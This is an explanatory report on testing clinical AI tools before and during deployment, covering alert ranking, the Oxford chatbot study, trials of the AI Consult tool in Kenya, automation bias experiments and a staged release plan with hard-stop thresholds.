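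Staff do better if they start with the highest scores, but how much better depends on how well the scores separate patients within the flagged group. If the scores of both kinds of patient follow bell curves of equal width, the top 30 will include about 10 of the 20. With perfect ranking, the top 30 would include all 16 of the 20 who were flagged. If the scores carried no information within the flagged group, the top 30 would include 4. Since alerts arrive throughout the day, the hospital would in practice raise the threshold until it produces about 30 alerts.

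*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a similar trade-off in a live test on 2,625 patients. Of the most urgent alerts, 60% were right, but they caught only 14% of deteriorations. NEWS2, the standard bedside score, caught 38% at a threshold of 7, and 16% of its alerts were right.

Whether fewer alerts are better depends on how much a needless review costs compared with a missed patient. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

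net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Here n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which a review seems worthwhile. If t is 10%, staff will accept up to nine needless reviews for each patient found, or up to 19 if t is 5%. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Patients reviewed | Found | Needless reviews | Net benefit, t = 10% | Net benefit, t = 5% |
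|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 alerts at random | 4.2 | 25.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 highest scores | 10 | 20 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| All 114 alerts | 16 | 98 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| All 1,000 patients | 20 | 980 | −88.9 | −31.6 |

If a review seems worthwhile only when the patient has at least a 10% chance of deteriorating, the hospital is better off reviewing the top 30 alerts than all 114, even if it has the staff. Only 6 of the other 84 alerts (7%) are for patients who deteriorate. If the threshold is 5%, those 84 reviews are worth doing, so the hospital has a case for more staff.

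The formula doesn't account for the limit of 30 reviews, so the hospital has to impose it separately. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* does this by setting the threshold from the share of patients staff can handle. It also allows for patients without an alert who would get the right care anyway. The same correction applies to patients with alerts. If nurses would have noticed 6 of the 10 patients in the top 30 in time, the system helped at most 4.

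Ranking can also leave some problems unattended. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated warnings for nine symptoms and capped the total at 10% of treatments. When warnings went to the highest risks regardless of symptom, none were for anxiety or nausea, because those symptoms worsened least often.

### What clinicians keep is not always right

A hospital choosing a note drafter or chatbot may also see figures from places already using it. These figures come from real work and cost little to collect, but they measure user acceptance.

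In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) propose measuring how much of a draft the clinician keeps. Both work for Knowtex, which sells the system they tested. Across more than a million signed notes, clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafted text, or all but about ten words of a 500-word draft. The lowest figure for any of the 13 specialties was 96.8%.

The measure gives every word the same weight. If a 400-word draft contains a tenfold overdose and the doctor corrects that one number, the score is 99.75%. If the draft leaves out the patient's chest pain and the doctor adds it, the score is 100%, because additions don't lower it. A high score can also come from standard phrases, text carried over from the last visit, or a doctor signing the note without reading it.

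Kang and Zhang acknowledge most of this. They say that an accepted draft isn't necessarily correct, and their protocol calls for reporting how much of the final note the system wrote and how many drafts clinicians never signed. They withheld both figures. Without them, a buyer can't tell whether the 97.99% reflects good clinical writing or text that nobody intended to edit.

Ratings of answers reflect only the users who give them. In the health record system that Unell and colleagues studied, residents used the tool often but seldom rated its answers, while nurses rated them more often. Users rejected about 39% of the rated answers in the test period, but that rate may not apply to the unrated ones.

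Clinicians can accept advice that is wrong, as the Kenyan clinics show. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the physicians who checked the clinics' records for hallucinations also found actively harmful advice from the model in 115 records (7.8%), and that 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. A measure of acceptance would have counted all 67 as successes. The reviewers found them only by checking the advice itself, which a hospital can do with a random sample of signed notes.

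## What happens when clinicians and patients use the system?

Simulations and silent trials can't fully predict what people will do with a system's advice, so researchers also have to test systems with people using them. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The Oxford team randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

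When the models received the whole scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its answers included one.

Choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient than naming the disease, but the chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

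### Where the right answer got lost

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models were about 26 percentage points less likely to mention a relevant condition in conversation than when given the full scenario. Participants then lost at least another 34 points by leaving the condition out of their final answers.

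Part of the loss in conversation came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

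Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Neither of the tests that the team tried without human participants would have predicted these results. On 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When the team replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did, so a developer couldn't estimate human results by subtracting a fixed amount from the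 simulated score.

### Old models and imaginary symptoms

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and far better models have since replaced the three it tested. The models alone already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly raise that figure. A newer model would have to help by asking better questions and presenting its answer more clearly. But the models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so more knowledge could help there.

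Better questions could recover the details that people leave out. It is less clear that a newer model would stop people from ignoring good suggestions. In the NOHARM study, even physicians left out many of the appropriate suggestions they got from GPT-5.4, a much later model. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them would do better.

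The other objection is that the participants were acting. Someone with a real headache has more reason to read the reply carefully and can answer questions the script doesn't cover. But the participants had the relevant facts written down in front of them, which gave them an advantage over real patients. The control group was acting too, so acting alone can't easily explain why participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Acting could still have exaggerated the gap between how well the models did alone and how well people did when using them.

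### AI Consult and fewer errors on paper

Clinicians know more than the public about which details matter and which suggestions are sensible. The best evidence on how they use a language model comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the record while the clinical officer fills it in. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback, and did so in about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means a moderate one. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can then continue without changing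 anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version of AI Consult. Penda had randomly given it to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

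The paper also reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, these figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that these high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

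More fundamentally, the panel could judge only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may come from better records of the same care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where a fuller note would make the most difference. When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians rated the visits, the measured benefit was larger (19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors). OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians.

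The results also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. AI Consult ran for clinicians in the comparison group too, but its alerts were hidden, so the team knew which ones those clinicians would have received. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the problems uncorrected almost as often as those who couldn't. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier testing hadn't shown. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers also began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues on uncorrected alerts. The reduction in errors was larger after these changes, so a clinic that installs the software without similar support may see less benefit.

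Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. The clinicians may have learned to practise better, to write notes that don't trigger alerts, or both.

### Harmful advice and prevented risks

In the review of Kenyan records, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes. The review covers July to September 2024, so it describes the first version of AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* also reports benefits. In 118 of the 1,469 visits (8.0%), the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was fully removed in the final notes.

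More visits had a risk removed than had a harmful recommendation kept, but this doesn't show whether the tool did more good than harm, since one serious error can outweigh several minor corrections. Clinicians also don't seem to have filtered out the bad advice well. They changed their notes in only 38% of visits, yet 58% of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes.

### What happened to 9,691 patients

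Neither study shows whether patients got better. Korom and colleagues asked some patients how they were feeling in routine follow-up calls, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began four days after that study ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failures included coming back with the same symptoms, needing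 unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result leans towards AI Consult even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

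### How adjustment can reverse a comparison

The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, so the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 401 of those in the control group. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

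This invented example shows how a tool can reduce failures at both of two clinics and still have the higher overall rate:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Most patients with the tool attended clinic A, where failure is common whatever the clinician does. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion this causes. The trial's analysis adjusts for differences between 16 clinics in a similar way, and also allows for some clinical officers having more failures than others.

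The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on how well the statistical model handles fewer than 200 failures spread over 103 clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. Some of that agreement comes from their method, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so it is weaker support than the count suggests.

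### What the interval leaves open

An odds ratio of 0.55 would mean that AI Consult prevented nearly half of all treatment failures, and 1.08 would mean that it caused a few more. In absolute terms, the trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, with an average of 5 fewer. This makes a large benefit unlikely but a modest one quite possible, so the result isn't evidence that the tool has no effect.

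The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, failures would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. Under the trial's own assumptions about clustering, an 80% chance of detecting that drop would require roughly 40,000 patients, about four times as many as it enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admission or death, could take more than 100,000.

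Hospital admission or death occurred in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it, and reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the tool. These numbers are too small to rule out a rare serious harm.

### Better notes and a similar fortnight

Reviewers of 2,000 visits in the trial rated the notes higher when clinicians had AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives this finding rather than the main result on treatment failure.

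Both findings can be true. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if their treatment isn't ideal, and only 2% of the trial's patients met the definition of failure. Suppose AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the earlier study implies, and one error in 50 leads to a failure within 14 days. AI Consult would then prevent only 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect. Other benefits, such as those from controlling high blood pressure, take years to appear.

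The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it, and they gave antibiotics to about the same share of patients with a fever (76%, compared with 79% without the tool). Average spending on antibiotics did fall by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of each use of the model.

The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

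The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Many of its clinicians had probably used the tool before the trial, and they shared clinics with colleagues who still had it. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the effect of introducing AI Consult to clinicians who had never seen it. Penda's clinics may also have had less to improve than others because of its regular audits and feedback.

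Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave the company computing credits and technical help to develop the tool, but had no role in the trial.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a second clinician examine every patient, because reviewers who read only the notes can't tell whether the first clinician missed a symptom.

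The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients. A community health worker saw the patient first and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. (A software fault had put the original plan first for the first few weeks, so the researchers dropped those patients from the ratings.)

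After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference well within the range of chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary drug, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

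Three academic doctors also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. By their assessment, the model's feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the assessment of the physicians who had met those patients, the reduction was 3.6 points and could have been due to chance.

This disagreement matters for AI Consult because its benefits also appeared mainly in reviews of written notes. But the academic doctors may have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement seems to involve people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or that the on-site physicians may have known better what would work for each patient. The 59 patients also weren't typical, since the researchers had picked them for their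 extreme ratings.

Laboratory tests were a third measure, one that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that did. They didn't find significantly more people with any of the three conditions. The on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they too failed to order tests for most patients with a urinary infection or anaemia.

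The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Hospitals often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's bad advice, but that check hardly worked in this study. However, the health workers had less training than doctors and knew that someone else would treat the patient.

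### Planting errors to measure automation bias

A small trial in Pakistan found that doctors can also be misled. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

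NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice. The second group received flawed advice on only half of the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

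Automation bias may not explain all of that difference. The comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores above what the physicians would have managed alone. A physician who ignored the flawed advice could therefore have scored lower than that group without being misled. A third group with no AI would have shown how much harm the errors did compared with having no advice. A real system would also hopefully be wrong in far fewer than half of its cases, which would mean fewer bad recommendations but might make doctors less watchful.

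A later trial suggests that warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both warnings together, so we can't tell which one worked. The ratings will help less if the other models share ChatGPT's mistakes, which is probably more likely with natural errors than with planted ones.

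### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Automation bias is a danger only if people use the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine study of Shaked, an emergency department system that suggests diagnoses and treatments. The study followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had the tool.

Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Use also fell within each shift: the odds of a doctor opening the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

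Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but a doctor near the end of a shift may also be finishing up with patients whose main decisions are already made. The drop over four weeks could be partly due to the novelty wearing off. Doctors were more likely to use the tool when arranging radiology consultations.

Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours. By contrast, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that the tool cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour at Rambam, the Haifa hospital that uses it. The measures differ, so both statements could be correct, but the study had a comparison group. Its result is weak evidence of what Shaked could do if doctors kept using it, but their reluctance is also relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

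### Discharge summaries in London

Language models may be better suited to drafting documents than to advising on a diagnosis, because the facts they need are already in the patient's record. For example, family doctors rely on discharge summaries to learn what happened in hospital and what to do next, but clinicians often write these summaries in a hurry.

A team at Imperial College London compared 645 discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini with 649 that clinicians had written for other hospital stays. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries reviewed them without knowing which were which. They would have signed 92% of the AI drafts with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries, according to the college's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*.

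The AI drafts also seemed safer. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that reviewers scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information at 3 or more in 26.2% of AI drafts and 45.1% of clinicians' summaries. For the follow-up plan, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The reviewers could check the full hospital record, which makes this stronger evidence than a rating of the summary alone. The clinicians' summaries came from ordinary practice, so they were a realistic standard for comparison.

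However, the reviewers looked back at stays from 2022 and 2023, and nobody used the AI drafts to care for a patient. Half of the patients had stayed three days or less, and longer, more complicated stays may be harder to summarise. About a quarter of the AI drafts still had a potentially harmful omission or error. In practice, a doctor would have to find the problem before signing, probably with less time than the reviewers had and knowing that most drafts are good.

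In a smaller study at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in live care for ten weeks to draft summaries of patients' stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings. Eleven doctors are too few to show how often a busy doctor would sign a draft with a serious error. A hospital could measure that in a simulation by planting errors in drafts, as the trial in Pakistan did with diagnoses, and counting how many the doctors correct.

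## How should testing be organised before deployment?

The methods described so far find different faults and require very different amounts of resources, so a hospital has to decide which to use, in what order, and what result would make it stop. Pat portal messages, the written questions patients send through a hospital's website or app, are a good worked example. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read them first, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, and clinics that serve poorer patients are often short of these staff.

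Software already does part of this job in places. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a telehealth network's system for spotting messages about crises such as suicidal thoughts. In a month with 102,471 messages it caught 98% of the crises, and 66% of its alerts were right. A specialist typically looked at a crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with 9 hours before. (There was no comparison group, but few other explanations could account for a change that large.)

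Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 messages a year, or about 400 per working day. Two per cent are urgent, meaning the patient needs a clinician that day. Staff currently read messages in order of arrival. A vendor offers a language model that scores each message for urgency, using the text and the patient's record, and moves the highest-scoring messages to the top. Nurses would read the top tenth within an hour and the rest by the end of the next working day.

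### Intended use, workflow and harms

The hospital first writes down the system's intended use, which is to rank unread messages from adult primary care patients so that nurses open the urgent ones sooner. It also writes down the prohibited uses: the system may not answer, close or hide a message, and managers may not use it to justify cutting the staff who read lower-ranked messages. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that an oversight body approve both the intended and prohibited uses, and name a clinician who is accountable for the system.

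The statement needs a measurable goal, such as opening 90% of urgent messages within an hour, so the hospital has to find out how well its staff do now. Few hospitals know, because they rarely monitor human performance task by task, as *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) points out.

The team next maps the workflow by following one message from the patient's phone to the nurse's reply. For example, a man writes at 9 p.m. on a Friday to ask for a refill, and mentions in the last line that his chest feels tight. A data feed adds his age and medicines, the model scores the message, the inbox sorts it, a medical assistant opens it and a nurse phones him. At each step, the team looks for weak points, which might be that nobody reads the inbox at weekends, that the model can't see an attached photo, or that the score reflects the refill request and not the chest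 tightness. The last of these is a known problem. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, a study of more than 4 million messages that software had labelled by topic, concluded that messages with several topics still needed better handling.

The hospital can use the map to list possible harms. The obvious one is an urgent message ranked near the bottom of the inbox. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) adds that newer messages could keep pushing a low-urgency message down, so that its sender waits far too long. The hospital can prevent that by moving messages up as they age. Other harms are a lower rank for patients who write in poor English, a data feed that fails without anyone noticing, and nurses who skim the lower ranks because the software has classed them as safe.

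Engineers often rank such a list with failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies three scores for each failure: how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example in which a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a model that gives unstable predictions scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, mostly because staff would be unlikely to notice. The scores are subjective. Liu and colleagues would use them only to decide what to test first, and warn against treating any score as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

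### Five stages and their pass marks

| Stage | What the hospital does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Ranks 15,000 past messages, about 300 of them urgent | 95% of urgent messages in the top tenth, with the 95% interval above 90%; no serious failure |
| Red-teaming and swaps | Clinicians and patients write 200 difficult messages; testers change names, spelling and labels in others | No serious failure left unrepaired; no consistent shift beyond that from harmless edits |
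| Simulation | Nurses work through a mock inbox with urgent messages planted in the lower ranks | Nurses find as many as they do in an unranked inbox |
| Silent trial | Ranks three months of live messages, about 500 of them urgent, out of sight of staff | Same as replay, plus a score for every message |
| First release | Two of twenty clinics use the ranking for twelve weeks | Nurses open urgent messages sooner; nobody waits over 72 hours; no serious failure |

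A serious failure here is a missed message whose delay, in the view of two physicians, could have killed or permanently injured the patient. The figures are illustrative, and another hospital could defend different ones. It matters more that the hospital sets them before anyone sees a result, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to accept a result that falls short, such as 88%.

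The system should pass only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the pass mark, here 90%. If the system puts 285 of 300 urgent messages in the top tenth, the estimate is 95% and the interval runs from 92% to 97%, so it passes. But a group of patients who send a tenth of the messages will have sent only about 30 of the urgent ones, too few for the lower end to exceed 90% even if the system puts them all in the top tenth. The hospital then needs to collect more urgent messages from that group or state that it doesn't know whether the system passes for them.

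The test messages should also include cases where it is unclear which patient is more urgent, because nurses need the most help with those. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* kept only test cases where one patient was clearly more urgent, so that each case had an unambiguous answer.

### No serious failures in 300 cases

If the true rate of serious failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, 300 cases would still contain no failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). If testers see no serious failures in 300 cases, they can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. More generally, the highest plausible rate after n cases without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

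| Independent cases with no serious failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 10 |

So a hospital that tests 300 random messages and finds nothing wrong could still have up to 1,000 serious failures a year, which in this example would be half of its urgent messages. The test is weak because a sample of 300 contains only about six urgent messages.

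Testing 300 urgent messages is far more informative. If the test finds no serious failures, the upper limit on their rate is about 1% of urgent messages, or 20 a year. One failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%, or 31 a year. To find 300 urgent messages, somebody has to read about 15,000 past ones, which takes 125 hours at half a minute each.

The calculation assumes independent cases, so thirty messages in ten versions each don't count as 300 cases. It also assumes that future messages will resemble past ones. Whether 20 a year is acceptable depends on how many patients come to serious harm now, when an urgent message sent on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

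### Why red-team cases can't supply the rate

Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a system that detects hip fractures. The auditors noticed that scans of abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, kept turning up among the errors, so they then labelled every such scan. The error rate was 50% in that group and 2.5% overall. The overall rate alone would have hidden this problem, but testing only abnormal bones would have overestimated the overall rate twentyfold.

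The auditors could at least count the abnormal scans, but red-teamers usually make up their cases, so nobody knows how common such cases are. Suppose the system misses 60 of the 200 difficult messages, a failure rate of 30%. At that rate, it would miss about 30 messages a year if one real message in 1,000 is like them, and about 600 if one in 50 is.

The rule of three doesn't apply either when red-teaming finds no failures, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places. To estimate a failure rate from a red-team finding, the hospital can search past messages for the pattern that caused the failure (say, an alarming symptom at the end of a refill request) and test a random sample of the matches.

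### The first release and who can stop it

Two clinics will send about 2,300 messages in twelve weeks, of which about 46 will be urgent. That is enough to see whether nurses open urgent messages sooner and whether they trust the ranking too much or too little, but not nearly enough to detect rare harm. A second nurse should therefore read the lower-ranked messages the same day during the release, so that ranking an urgent message too low delays the patient's care by hours rather than days.

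The nurse in charge of the inbox should be able to switch it back to order of arrival at once, without asking anyone. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends more generally that the people who oversee a system have both the authority and the technical means to turn it off. The accountable clinician can suspend the project at any stage. Restarting it should require a committee decision in which the project's sponsor has no vote.

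Liu and colleagues recommend hard-stop thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital takes it out of use immediately, without needing a further decision. For the message ranker, the hospital might set thresholds of one serious failure that the old method would have avoided and 1% of messages without a score in a day.

Liu and colleagues also note that switching off the ranking can do harm. After a year of using it, the clinics may no longer have enough staff to read everything promptly in order of arrival. The hospital should keep the old routine usable and practise it occasionally.

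### FURM, the algorithmic audit and DECIDE-AI

Hospitals don't have to invent all this. Three published schemes cover different parts of it.

| | FURM assessment | Medical algorithmic audit | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to adopt a system | Find out how a system fails | Report a small live study properly |
| When | Before release, with plans for afterwards | Before and during use, repeatedly | After the first live use |
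| Main requirements | Simulated benefit, costs, ethics interviews, an owner and a budget, silent then live release, monitoring plan | Intended use, ranked risks, review of errors, subgroup and adversarial tests, plan to reduce risk | 27 items, including software version, user training, errors, changes made during the study and how often users agreed with the system |
| Result | Recommendation to hospital leaders | Report with actions, up to withdrawal | Published study |

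Stanford Health Care uses the first of these, FURM, which stands for Fair, Useful and Reliable Models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The most distinctive step is a simulation of how much good a system could do when staff are limited, such as when there are 114 alerts and time for 30. Ethicists also interview developers, clinicians and patients, which takes up to 30 days and 8 to 10 interviews, according to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. A trained panel of patients advises on questions such as how to balance false alarms against misses. For the message ranker, the question is whether everyone else should wait longer so that nurses can check more possible emergencies.

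FURM has no red-teaming stage, so a hospital that adopted it would have to add one. The medical algorithmic audit provides much of what is missing. Its testers look for patterns in the errors, compare subgroups, and feed the system difficult or altered inputs. Liu and colleagues designed it for hospitals as well as developers, and list separately what each can do about a fault. A developer can retrain the model, while a hospital can change the data going in, add a human check, or stop using the system for the patients it handles badly. Excluding those patients could leave them with worse care than everyone else, though.

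DECIDE-AI covers the write-up of the first release. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) drew it up with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It doesn't require an early study to have a comparison group, and it allows the team to modify the system during the study as long as the report gives the date of each change, the reason and what happened next. Vasey and colleagues say that following the checklist isn't evidence of a good study, since a team can report a weak design in full.

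The schemes also differ in how they treat cost. A FURM assessment examines projected cost early, whereas the DECIDE-AI experts dropped both proposed items on health economics because they considered it a separate matter.

### Two of six projects went ahead

Few publications report how many projects such reviews stop. In one that does, Callahan and colleagues found that two of the first six projects assessed at Stanford moved towards implementation: a screening tool for narrowed leg arteries and a tool to improve documentation and billing codes.

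The others were held back mostly for financial reasons. A tool to spot heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few for the cost. A plan to keep about 700 cancer patients a year out of the emergency department relied on full-time nurses to contact them. A model for sepsis acquired in hospital would also have needed outside funding. Callahan and colleagues give no reason for the sixth, which estimated calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans.

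None of these projects stopped because it had failed a safety test, and only one of the six had gone through the later stages of assessment. The figure of two out of six therefore reflects how selectively Stanford funded projects. A hospital that judges tools this way should watch for a bias against tools for rare emergencies, which help few patients but may help each one a great deal. HEAL-AI reports that its ethics reviews sometimes help Stanford reject projects, but gives no number.

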